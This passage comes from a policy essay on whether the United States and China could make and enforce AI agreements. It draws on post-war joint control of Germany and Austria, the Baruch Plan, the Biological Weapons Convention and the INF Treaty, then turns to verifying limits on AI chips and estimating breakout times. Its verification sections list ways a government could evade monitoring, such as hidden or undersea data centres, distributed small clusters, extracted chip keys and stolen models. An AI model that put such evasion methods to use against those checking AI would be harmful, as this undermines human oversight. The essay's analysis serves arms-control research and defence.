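The largest difference, which Walter herself draws, is that a state that makes peace with another state keeps its army and its borders, so it may be no worse off than before if the other side cheats. The United States and China would be in that position under most AI agreements. Neither could arrest the other's politicians or take over its police, and neither would live under the other's garrison, as Tibet and Hong Kong did. The fate of the Czech ministers and the Dalai Lama is therefore weak evidence of whether Beijing would keep to a limit on AI training.

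Nuclear weapons provide this protection only as long as AI can't defeat them. If superintelligence could defeat them, a government that closed its leading AI project to join a common one, as Goldstein and Salib propose, would be much like a rebel army handing in its guns. The government might discover a secret project by the other side only when it was too late to restart its own. A limit set well below superintelligence is safer in this respect, because each country keeps its engineers and chips.

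Walter's remedy, an outside guarantor, is also unavailable. A guarantor needs its own reason to uphold the bargain, enough force to punish either side, and a visible sign that it will act, such as troops on the ground. No third country could use force against the United States or China with any hope of success. Countries that make essential chipmaking equipment could stop supplying a government that cheated, but that would not protect the other government from an AI system that had already been built.

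That leaves each government to defend its own share, which Meng and colleagues call enforcement through force. A Chinese claim on American AI revenue would resemble the Saudi public jobs, while computing power on Chinese soil would resemble the ten divisions, because it could help China defend its share but could also be used against the United States. In a related model, Paine finds that a concession that raises a weak challenger to middling strength can bring on the overthrow the ruler wanted to avoid. The model does not include nuclear weapons, so the result may not hold between great powers, but it is a reason to be cautious about moving large numbers of chips early in a bargain.

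Some failures of 1946 had little to do with civil war and could recur in an AI agreement. The truce teams could act only if both sides agreed, and the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would likewise let the United States and China each veto an inspection of itself. Communist commanders avoided the limit on divisions by calling soldiers militia, and a government could avoid a limit on chips by not reporting some of them.

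The lesson of the interior ministries applies most directly to a joint laboratory. Equal numbers of American and Chinese directors would matter less than who guarded the data centres, controlled the power supply and held the model files. If the laboratory's machines were all in one country, that country's police could lock out the other country's directors within hours.

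## Joint control between rival great powers

Rival states have occasionally tried to govern something together while each kept its own army and territory, as the United States and China would under any AI agreement. The closest examples date from just after the Second World War, when the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France jointly occupied Germany and Austria, and argued at the United Nations over who should own the world's uranium.

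### Germany, where any power could block a decision

The American, British and Soviet governments agreed in November 1944 on how they would run Germany after its defeat, and France joined them the next year. The *Agreement between the Allies on Control Machinery in Germany* (CVCE, 1944) gave each commander-in-chief supreme authority in his own zone. Matters affecting the whole country would go to a Control Council of the commanders, which had to meet at least every ten days and make its decisions unanimously.

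The Allied Control Council handled a fair amount of routine business. In the first half of 1946 it passed laws on housing, labour courts and works councils, taxed tobacco and beer, and controlled scientific research, according to the list of laws in its gazette (Allied Control Council, 1947).

The Allied Control Council did much worse on questions that would shape Germany's future. At Potsdam in 1945, the American, British and Soviet leaders had called for central German departments for finance, transport and a few other subjects. France, a democracy, did the first serious damage with the veto when it blocked those departments that autumn, because it had not attended Potsdam and feared a strong Germany.

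When the Allied Control Council in occupied Germany could not agree, each commander ran his own zone as he liked. A government that preferred its own policy to a common one therefore lost little from deadlock. The Soviet authorities broke up large estates and pushed the Social Democrats in their zone into a merger with the Communists. The Americans stopped sending reparations from their zone in May 1946, and in January 1947 they joined its economy with the British zone's.

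In early 1948, the Western governments met in London to plan a West German state. At the Council's meeting on 20 March, the Soviet commander, Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, demanded to know what they had decided. When his colleagues would not tell him, he walked out, and the Council never governed again. Three months later the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin.

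One narrower body, an air safety centre in Berlin, survived the quarrel. Officers from all four countries handled flight plans there together throughout the blockade and until 1990. They all wanted to prevent collisions, and the work gave nobody power over Germany. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing set up in 2026 is much more like the air safety centre than the Council.

### Austria, where no single power could block most laws

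Austria began with the same rule, under a July 1945 agreement that set up an Allied Council of four commissioners whose decisions had to be unanimous. That December, Austria's newly elected parliament proposed a constitutional amendment, and the occupying powers could not agree unanimously to accept it, as Hansard (1946) records.

The four powers signed a new agreement on 28 June 1946, which the UK Foreign Office's *Control Machinery and Zones of Occupation in Austria* (1946) reprints. Austria's government still had to submit its laws to the Council, but it could put an ordinary law into effect if the Council did not object within 31 days. Since the Council could still act only unanimously, a single power could no longer block an ordinary law unless the other three also objected. Constitutional laws still needed the Council's written approval.

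| Powers opposed to a law | Control Council law in Germany | Ordinary Austrian law | Austrian constitutional law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| One, two or three | Fails | Passes after 31 days | Fails |
| All four | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Soviet negotiators may not have realised how much they were giving up. They could not take it back later, because the agreement could be changed only if all four powers agreed.

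The new rule was tested early, in July 1946, when Austria's parliament nationalised about 70 companies, including some that the Soviet Union claimed as German property. Only the Soviet commissioner objected, and because the rule had ended Moscow's veto over Austrian law, the law took effect. But the rule could not remove Soviet troops, and Soviet authorities kept the factories in their own zone and ran them for years. They had some basis for this in the agreement, which let each commissioner act alone in his zone on several subjects, including German property, when the Council took no action.

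Austria also had advantages that no voting rule could have given Germany. It held a free election in November 1945, and all four powers recognised the resulting government, so it could run the country when the Council was deadlocked. The Communists won only 4 of the 165 seats and lost the Interior Ministry, the post their counterparts in eastern Europe used to take power. Germany had no national government. It also had nearly ten times as many people as Austria and far more industry, so each side had more to fear from a Germany allied with the other.

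The occupation still lasted ten years. The powers were discussing a treaty by 1947, and a draft from that year in US State Department files already banned Austria from uniting with Germany. The final version in CVCE's *State Treaty for the Re-establishment of an Independent and Democratic Austria* contains the ban in almost the same words. Soviet policy, however, had changed. Stalin died in 1953, and in April 1955 his successors offered to withdraw if Austria became neutral. The four powers signed the treaty on 15 May, and their troops left by late October. Austria agreed to pay for the Soviet-held companies with goods worth $150 million.

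Joint control worked in Austria, but the task was unusual. The four powers were supervising a country they had all promised to leave, and under the 1946 agreement they were to help its government take full control as quickly as possible. Partners in a joint AI laboratory would have no such government to take over decisions when they disagreed. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a disagreement would instead stop a medium-sized training run, since either country could block it. That is a sensible rule if the main danger is a reckless run. But the chips would still be on national territory, and a government could keep using them after a deadlock, as the Soviet Union did with the Austrian factories.

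### The American plan for atomic energy

In January 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find a way to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. That March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out a detailed plan for the State Department. It is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who headed the supervising committee, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the group of consultants that wrote it.

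The consultants did not think inspections would be enough, as Zaidi and Dafoe explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own all the uranium and thorium, run every mine, refinery and factory that could contribute to a bomb, and carry out its own research. Countries could still run power stations on material treated to make it useless in weapons. The consultants were wrong to think this treatment would work.

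International ownership would have made cheating easier to recognise. Inspectors who find a nationally owned uranium plant have to work out what its owner intends. If only the Authority may run such plants, any other plant is a violation, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also have spread its plants among several countries. If the system had collapsed and governments had seized the plants on their soil, no country would have had much of a head start.

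The United States would have given up its advantages in stages, ending with its bombs. The report set no date for the country to stop making new ones. Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants understood that Washington would be cautious because any knowledge it shared could speed up a rival's work on a bomb.

### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's answer

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan. Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies, and he wanted an early survey of the world's uranium. His biggest change was to demand "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and to say that no country should be able to protect itself with its veto in the Security Council (speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

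Baruch's reason was that a country might build a bomb quickly if it seized one of the Authority's plants. He estimated that this might take 12 months, or much less if the country had prepared in secret, compared with several years for a country starting from nothing. He also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic research so that it could recognise misuse. The joint AI laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose would likewise have to stay ahead of everyone else.

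Other delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Zaidi and Dafoe report that several Americans, including Acheson, thought it pointless. If a great power started building bombs, the others could go to war with it whether or not the Security Council approved, and a vote would not make that war less dangerous. The clause still mattered to Moscow, because the United States and its friends had a majority at the United Nations and could have used that majority to authorise action against the Soviet Union. Baruch had stressed the veto so much in public that he could hardly drop the clause.

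Gromyko (1946) gave the Soviet answer five days later in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*. He wanted to ban the bomb first and leave atomic industry under national control.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous atomic work | The Authority | The Authority, with more mining and refining left to companies | National governments |
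| When American bombs go | In the last stage | Once the system of control is working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| What happens to a violator | No fixed penalty, but other countries get early warning | Punishment that no veto can stop | Penalties under national law, with the veto kept |

Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States almost at once but done little to stop a secret Soviet programme. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that on 31 July he said the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated.

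The Soviet position shifted in the autumn. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that it appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested offering permanent international control with special inspection bodies under the Security Council, and Stalin approved. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, describes their cables. The offer brought the two sides closer on inspection but not on the veto or the order of disarmament.

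The Commission adopted its report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946). Its draft conclusions called a ban on atomic weapons essential but not enough on its own to protect countries that obeyed it, according to a translation from the Wilson Center. The Soviet Union could still veto the report in the Security Council, so the plan never took effect. It was dead by early 1947, according to a history by OSTI, the US energy department's scientific information office.

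Neither country had paused its programme. The United States exploded two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July. Soviet physicists started their first reactor on 25 December, five days before the vote, and tested a bomb in August 1949.

### Whether Stalin would have accepted other terms

In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, so Baruch's terms cannot have caused it. He opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country, and he thought he could catch up with the Americans or make up for their bombs with larger conventional forces. Holloway argues that Stalin had a good reason to make proposals even if he didn't want an agreement, because a reasonable-sounding alternative would reduce the political benefits of the American monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

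Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs either, which supports a different reading. The American plan asked the Soviet Union to reveal its secrets and accept limits while the United States still had its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made this criticism in 1946. He said that Moscow had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium deposits, and that Baruch wanted to see both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, since Washington could have ended the process after the survey, having given up very little.

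The survey could also have revealed targets for American bombers. The Soviets had reason to fear this, because senior American generals, including Curtis LeMay and Carl Spaatz, wanted to use force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would therefore have alarmed the Soviets.

Truman refused to give up American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Each government wanted the other to make itself vulnerable first. The Soviet position had not changed by November 1948, when a draft directive to the Soviet delegation described quotas on atomic production as useless without a ban on atomic weapons, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*.

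Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any of several causes would have been enough to make the Baruch Plan fail. Given how early and how hard Stalin pursued the bomb, he would probably have refused even terms under which both countries took comparable risks, but nobody offered him such terms. His refusal of Baruch's terms is therefore weak evidence about party-states in general, since a democracy in the same position might well have refused too.

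British conduct supports that suspicion. Britain voted for the Baruch plan on 30 December, and nine days later a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. They knew by then that the plan was unlikely to take effect, so they were not exactly going back on their vote. They were also unwilling to depend on the United States, their closest ally, which had stopped sharing atomic secrets with them the previous August.

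### The Biological Weapons Convention

Governments later had more success with agreements that required each of them to give something up but set up no common institution. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but it doesn't provide for routine inspections. A government that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation of itself.

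The Soviet Union violated the Convention from the day it took effect. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation set up in the early 1970s. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people to work on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States voiced its suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them, and Moscow repeated its explanation until Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the truth in 1992.

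The Soviet biological weapons programme is strong evidence for the instrumental claim. The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, gained a reputation for restraint by joining it, and then expanded the programme it had agreed to give up. The United States had not provoked this expansion, since Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969.

Without inspections, the United States also could not prove that it was complying. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only after visiting former American weapons sites in December 1991. Visits ten years earlier would have removed one justification for the Soviet programme, though they might not have ended it.

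The United States had accepted the risk of Soviet cheating partly because it did not think it needed biological weapons. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, but those weapons might not offset a rival's secret lead in AI.

### The INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Both governments declared how many they had and where they kept them. Inspectors then checked the numbers, watched the missiles being destroyed, and made short-notice visits to declared sites. American inspectors also kept a permanent watch at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

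By the middle of 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. A party-state had given up more than twice as many weapons as its rival and had let foreign officers count them, which is hard to reconcile with the view that no agreement binds such a state. The deal was still valuable to Gorbachev because it removed American missiles in Europe that could hit Soviet territory within minutes, while the Soviet missiles he gave up could not reach most of the United States.

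The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia, no longer a party-state but still authoritarian, of having tested a banned cruise missile. American intelligence later said it thought Russia had concealed the missile's purpose by splitting the tests. Russia first tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested it from a mobile launcher, but over less than 500 kilometres. Neither test alone would have shown that Russia was building a banned weapon.

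Russia denied the charge and said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. American officials also complained that it did not limit China, which had built large numbers of such missiles. The treaty worked best in the years when inspectors were visiting, but they might not have caught the new missile even if their visits had continued, because they could visit only declared sites.

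### Whether joint control or mutual limits lasted better

| Arrangement | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Control Council in Germany | Joint control | Broke down in less than three years |
| Allied Council in Austria | Joint control, with the veto restricted | Lasted ten years and ended by treaty |
| Atomic Development Authority | Joint control | Never came into being |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Mutual limit without inspections | Still in force, but the Soviet Union violated it for 17 years |
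| INF Treaty | Mutual limit with inspections until 2001 | Lasted 31 years and removed 2,692 missiles |

The mutual limit with inspections did best, partly because it required less frequent agreement. The Control Council needed a new agreement every time circumstances changed, so any new quarrel could stop it. The INF Treaty needed the two governments to agree once, and their inspectors could then keep counting missiles while the governments quarrelled about everything else. But AI changes much faster than missiles did, so a fixed limit on training would soon need revision, and the parties would then face some of the Control Council's difficulties.

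Five cases are too few to settle the question, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to joint control. Governments can choose to limit only the weapons they are willing to give up, but the four powers had to do something about Germany, the most valuable territory in Europe. The INF Treaty also left each side with thousands of other nuclear weapons, so both could tolerate some uncertainty about cheating. Aschenbrenner doubts that an AI agreement would leave that much room for uncertainty.

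## Whether an AI agreement could be enforced without trust

Suppose the weak version of the instrumental claim is true of both governments, so that each will keep an AI agreement only while it benefits from doing so. The agreement could still hold if a government that cheated would probably be caught early and would lose more by being caught than it could gain by cheating. Whether those conditions are met depends on how well outsiders can find AI chips and tell what they are being used for, how long a secret project would take, and what other governments could do to stop it.

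### The main methods and their readiness

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips and concluded that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful because they think governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. The table combines their judgements with those of Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*.

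| Method | Readiness | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site, with cameras | Usable now | Chips nobody declared |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Usable now for large sites | Small or disguised sites |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Usable now | Projects whose staff stay silent |
| Locating chips by signal timing | Near term | Chips that lack the feature or have lost their secret key |
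| Re-running samples of declared work | Needs a computing site both sides trust | Work on undeclared chips |
| Meters and off-switches inside chips | Years of research, then years to spread | Older chips |

IFP counts barely 50 people worldwide working on the technical side of the research, and calls even that an optimistic measure.

### Finding the chips

Each government would first declare its chips. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show that none were removed. They would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced AI processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. China's own chip factories would need inspectors too.

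Chips already in circulation are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

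Satellites can find a data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooled machinery that looks odd on a small building. The cooling units for 1,000 chips resemble those of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study of public images, so intelligence agencies may do better, but a government trying to hide a site would make detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

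One suggested hiding place for a secret data center is the seabed, where cold water would carry away the heat. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s would draw 150 to 200 megawatts, which an undersea cable could easily supply. Repairs would be much harder than supplying power. Meta's training of a model on 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Teague and colleagues therefore consider a disguised or underground site on land more likely. Frequent repairs could expose a land site too, since every technician who enters might talk about it.

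A government could also cheat by linking thousands of small clusters over the internet instead of using large sites. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, so each cluster would have to stay within that limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes counting a cluster's memory as well as its speed, which would nearly double the cost of cheating this way and require five times as many sites. Technicians would then have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and MIRI thinks one of the technicians would inevitably report the operation or lead foreign intelligence to a site.

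The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason to doubt that an AI agreement could be enforced without trust. It involved tens of thousands of people, yet for years the United States could not prove its suspicions. A hidden AI project would be harder to supply, because it would need chips that only a few factories make. But whistleblowers are a less reliable safeguard in China, because an engineer there who wanted to report a violation would probably have to leave the country first.

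Inspectors would also need access to other countries. IFP reports the White House's claim that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips rented in Thailand. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits of what cloud companies rent to customers as a novel method, and on-site inspection as established but invasive. It also suggests that export controls could be a trial for treaty verification, because enforcing them requires many of the same checks.

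Signal timing could eventually make some of these visits unnecessary. A server at a known location sends a coded message to a chip, and a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, because no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could send the reply from a different machine.

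### Telling what the chips are doing

Many chips used to run AI models for customers can also train new ones, so counting chips is not enough to show that a country is obeying a limit on training. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a data centre records what each chip did, and inspectors re-run a sample of the work to see whether they get the same results. If the inspectors can account for nearly all of the chips' time, too little is left for a forbidden training run.

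The share of chip time that inspectors must account for depends on the agreement's limit on computation. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that speed, and inspectors can account for 95 per cent of the chips' time. The missing 5 per cent would take almost eight years to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, but only about six days to reach 10^24, the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft. A lower ceiling keeps countries further from dangerous AI but requires far stricter accounting of chip time.

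Re-running work means showing someone else valuable code and data, so both governments would need a computing site that they trusted not to leak them, and no such site exists. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that passes in and out of a cluster, which would give inspectors raw evidence to compare with the declared work. IFP describes an AI system that would examine the secret records, report only whether the owner had broken the rules, and then erase its memory, but both governments would first have to trust that system.

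Cruder methods avoid the need to look at the work. Inspectors could divide chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection would be enough for sending text to customers but too slow for the constant exchange of data in ordinary training. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. However, developers are learning to train with less communication, and Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the largest models have many more.)

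Software can also infer from a cluster's power use and network traffic whether it is training a model. It has been right 95 per cent of the time when nobody was trying to fool it, according to Ansari, but researchers have not systematically tested it against deliberate disguise. Meters inside the chips would be more reliable, but leading chip companies might need 18 months to four years to develop them, and the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough.

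A complete halt is much easier to check than a selective limit, because inspectors can confirm that a data centre has no power, and doing so reveals nothing about its models. IFP says that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably need drastic measures, such as closing data centres or inspecting them on a large scale. It therefore wants American intelligence agencies to improve their monitoring of foreign chips, in case Washington needs an agreement before better verification tools exist.

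### How long a breakout would take

To enforce an agreement, other governments would have to find a secret training run, agree that it was a violation and stop it before it finished. Suppose a government has hidden 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations would take 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

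The table varies the number of chips and the amount of computation the run requires.

| Hidden chips | 5 × 10^26 operations | A third as many | A tenth as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 years | 16 months | 145 days |
| 100,000 | 145 days | 48 days | 14 days |
| 1,000,000 | 14 days | 5 days | 35 hours |

These times are too short in one respect, because a real project would also need chips for experiments and would probably have some failed runs. It might also use its chips less efficiently if it spread them over many sites. If the chips ran at 20 per cent of full speed, every figure would double.

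Better training methods would help a country that cheats. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, as in one estimate cited by Scher and colleagues, a country moves one column to the right in a year. If it falls tenfold each year, as IFP thinks possible, the 145 days become 14 after a year. Scher and colleagues' draft restricts research for this reason, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments could check such restrictions. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and few people can now advance the frontier, so inspectors would know roughly where to look. Inspectors would lose some of that advantage if AI systems took over the research.

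Stealing a model could shorten the time even more. IFP says that well-resourced state hackers can already steal the files of leading models and that AI companies cannot stop them. A government with a stolen model would not have to repeat the original training. If improving the model took a tenth as much computation as the original training, 10,000 hidden chips could do it in 145 days. If the stolen model was already dangerous enough, the government would need only enough chips to run it.

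A government could also break out openly by expelling the inspectors and using its declared chips, of which it might have a million or more. Everyone would know on the first day, but the run could finish within two weeks. Cameras and satellites would then be of little further use, and the outcome would depend on how fast other governments could act.

### What would make cheating a bad bet

Suppose other governments have a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering a secret project, and a government that is caught in time gains nothing from cheating. Cheating is a bad bet if the penalty times the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain times the chance of getting away with it.

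| Length of the project | Chance of discovery | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 per cent | About 20 times the gain |
| 145 days | 40 per cent | About 1.5 times the gain |
| 2 years | 92 per cent | Less than a tenth of the gain |

The 10 per cent figure is invented, but it illustrates why a project's length matters so much. Ordinary sanctions might deter a project that takes two years, but no realistic penalty would deter one that promised a decisive advantage within two weeks.

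The mildest penalty is to withdraw benefits. In a collection of essays, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller considers rewards as a way to prevent attacks on AI projects. He thinks rewards work best when they are continuous and depend on good behaviour. Under an AI agreement, China might lose its access to American models or its share of their income if it cheated. But a government that expected to have superintelligence within months would not worry much about losing access to the previous year's American models.

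Cutting off the supply of chips would hurt more, but the effect would be slow because the chips a country already owns keep working. The threat also weakens as China stockpiles chips. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), some researchers estimate that American rules would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips China's own factories were expected to make in 2026. Once the chips are in China, Washington has little power to check how their owners use them.

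Engineers have proposed chips that slow down or stop unless someone regularly renews a digital licence. Under one such scheme, a chip with an expired licence would run at 1 per cent of its normal speed. Whoever controlled the licences could then threaten to slow chips already in use, as well as to cut off future supply. But China is unlikely to build its economy on chips that Washington can switch off, and Ansari thinks many other states would refuse too. If both governments had to approve each renewal, each could shut down the other's data centres in an unrelated quarrel.

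China has fewer ways to penalise the United States. It could restrict exports of rare earths, as it has done before, but it does not control the supply of the best chips. An agreement that only the United States could enforce would give China a good reason to prepare a secret AI project.

The other side could also respond to cheating by resuming its own training. Suppose China trains a forbidden model on 100,000 hidden chips, while the United States has a million in declared data centres and has kept its research teams together. If American intelligence discovers the project by day 130, the United States could still finish the same training run by day 145. China would have risked the benefits of the agreement without gaining a lead. But China has about a tenth of America's computing power, so it could not catch up if the Americans cheated. This method protects only the side with more chips,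 unless the agreement first makes the two countries' stocks more equal.

### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a harsher deterrent in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They argue that if any state made a bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. Each government would refrain from such a bid because it expected sabotage. They call the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

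The threat suits governments that do not trust each other, because it requires no promises. It could also help enforce a treaty. Scher and colleagues' draft, for example, allows members to attack a forbidden project as a last resort. But the threat does not replace verification because, as Teague and colleagues point out, deterrence also depends on being able to locate a rival's computing power.

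The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak because the timing differs. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, while a government relying on sabotage would have to strike before its rival finished the model, on whatever evidence it had. Destroying a data centre achieves little once someone has copied the model elsewhere. But if the government struck too early, it might start a war over a project that was legal or would have failed.

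Mueller identifies further difficulties with such attacks. An attack small enough to stay secret may do too little damage, while crippling the large and varied American AI industry would take far more than a few low-casualty strikes. Secret attacks are also tempting, because a victim that cannot tell who was responsible cannot easily retaliate. And a government losing the race might welcome an exchange in which both sides lose data centres, since its rival would lose more. The threat could then encourage governments to attack projects that broke no agreement.

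Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that clear rules about what would provoke an attack reduce the risk of mistakes. Mueller accepts that clear limits make a threat more believable, but warns that an opponent may then safely go right up to them. He also doubts that the United States could easily make itself vulnerable enough to reassure China, because American data centres are numerous and belong to private companies. Protecting models from theft by foreign hackers also makes it harder for a foreign government to disrupt them without bombs.

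Sabotage therefore seems more useful as a last-resort threat against an obvious breakout than as a routine way to enforce limits. If one government expelled all the inspectors and turned on a million chips, its rival would have few other options.

### Whether breakout is too easy

The calculations support Aschenbrenner's fear that either side could break out of an early treaty, at least if the treaty stops both countries one training run short of superintelligence. A hidden cluster that nobody can confidently rule out could then complete that run in 145 days, and a stolen model or a better method could reduce this to weeks.

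A much lower limit would give more protection. A government that broke it would start several generations behind and need a series of large training runs, with experiments between them, and each would give its rival another chance to notice. Two years of such work would be quite risky even if the chance of discovery were only 10 per cent a month. The protection would last only while the two governments kept lowering the limit or slowed research into better methods.

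Aschenbrenner also assumes that the winner of a breakout could disarm its rival. The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in the same collection as Mueller's essay. He argues that no AI could make a first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power reliable, because the attacker could not test its plan in the real world and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. If Fearon is right, a country that cheated successfully would gain a great deal but would still face a nuclear-armed rival, so heavy penalties might outweigh the gain. If Aschenbrenner is right, penalties would come too late, and the project would have to be stopped before it succeeded.

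### Why limits are easier to check than shared control

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors have to establish how much computation went into a model, but not what the model is for, because the limit applies equally to a hospital's model and an army's. This avoids part of a problem that Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe in another of the essays collected by Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look alike and an inspection close enough to tell them apart would expose industrial and military secrets. Inspectors checking a training limit might still see things that the owners wanted to hide, but they would have less reason to look for them.

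If the partners in Goldstein and Salib's proposed joint laboratory wanted to rule out certain weapons, or secret work on a better model, each would have to know how the other was using its half of the computing power. Even with good monitoring, they would still have to agree on which uses to forbid.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel and require military AI to use separate hardware or visible technical markers. This might help governments that want others to recognise their weapons, but it would do little to catch a partner that left the markers off.

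The closest technical equivalent to shared control is a lock with several keys, like the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. A training run would start only after every required government had approved it with its own cryptographic key. Ansari rates the idea as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype or worked out who should hold the keys and what should happen if a holder does not respond. Such a lock could stop either partner from starting a run alone on the joint laboratory's machines, but it would not cover chips hidden elsewhere. Either partner could also keep the laboratory idle by withholding its key.

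## Comparing the dangers of racing with those of sharing

Comparing an agreement with China to only the best or worst outcome of a race is unfair, because a country that refuses an agreement cannot choose how the race ends. An agreement looks worse than a world that democracies lead safely, even if China keeps it perfectly, and better than nuclear war or AI that nobody can control, even if China cheats.

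### A simple model

Suppose an American government rates safe democratic leadership in advanced AI at 1, a world in which the United States and China share control at 0.8, and both Chinese dominance and a catastrophe, such as nuclear war or loss of control over AI, at 0. It thinks a race carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and that, if none happens, the democracies have an 80 per cent chance of leading. The expected value of racing is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

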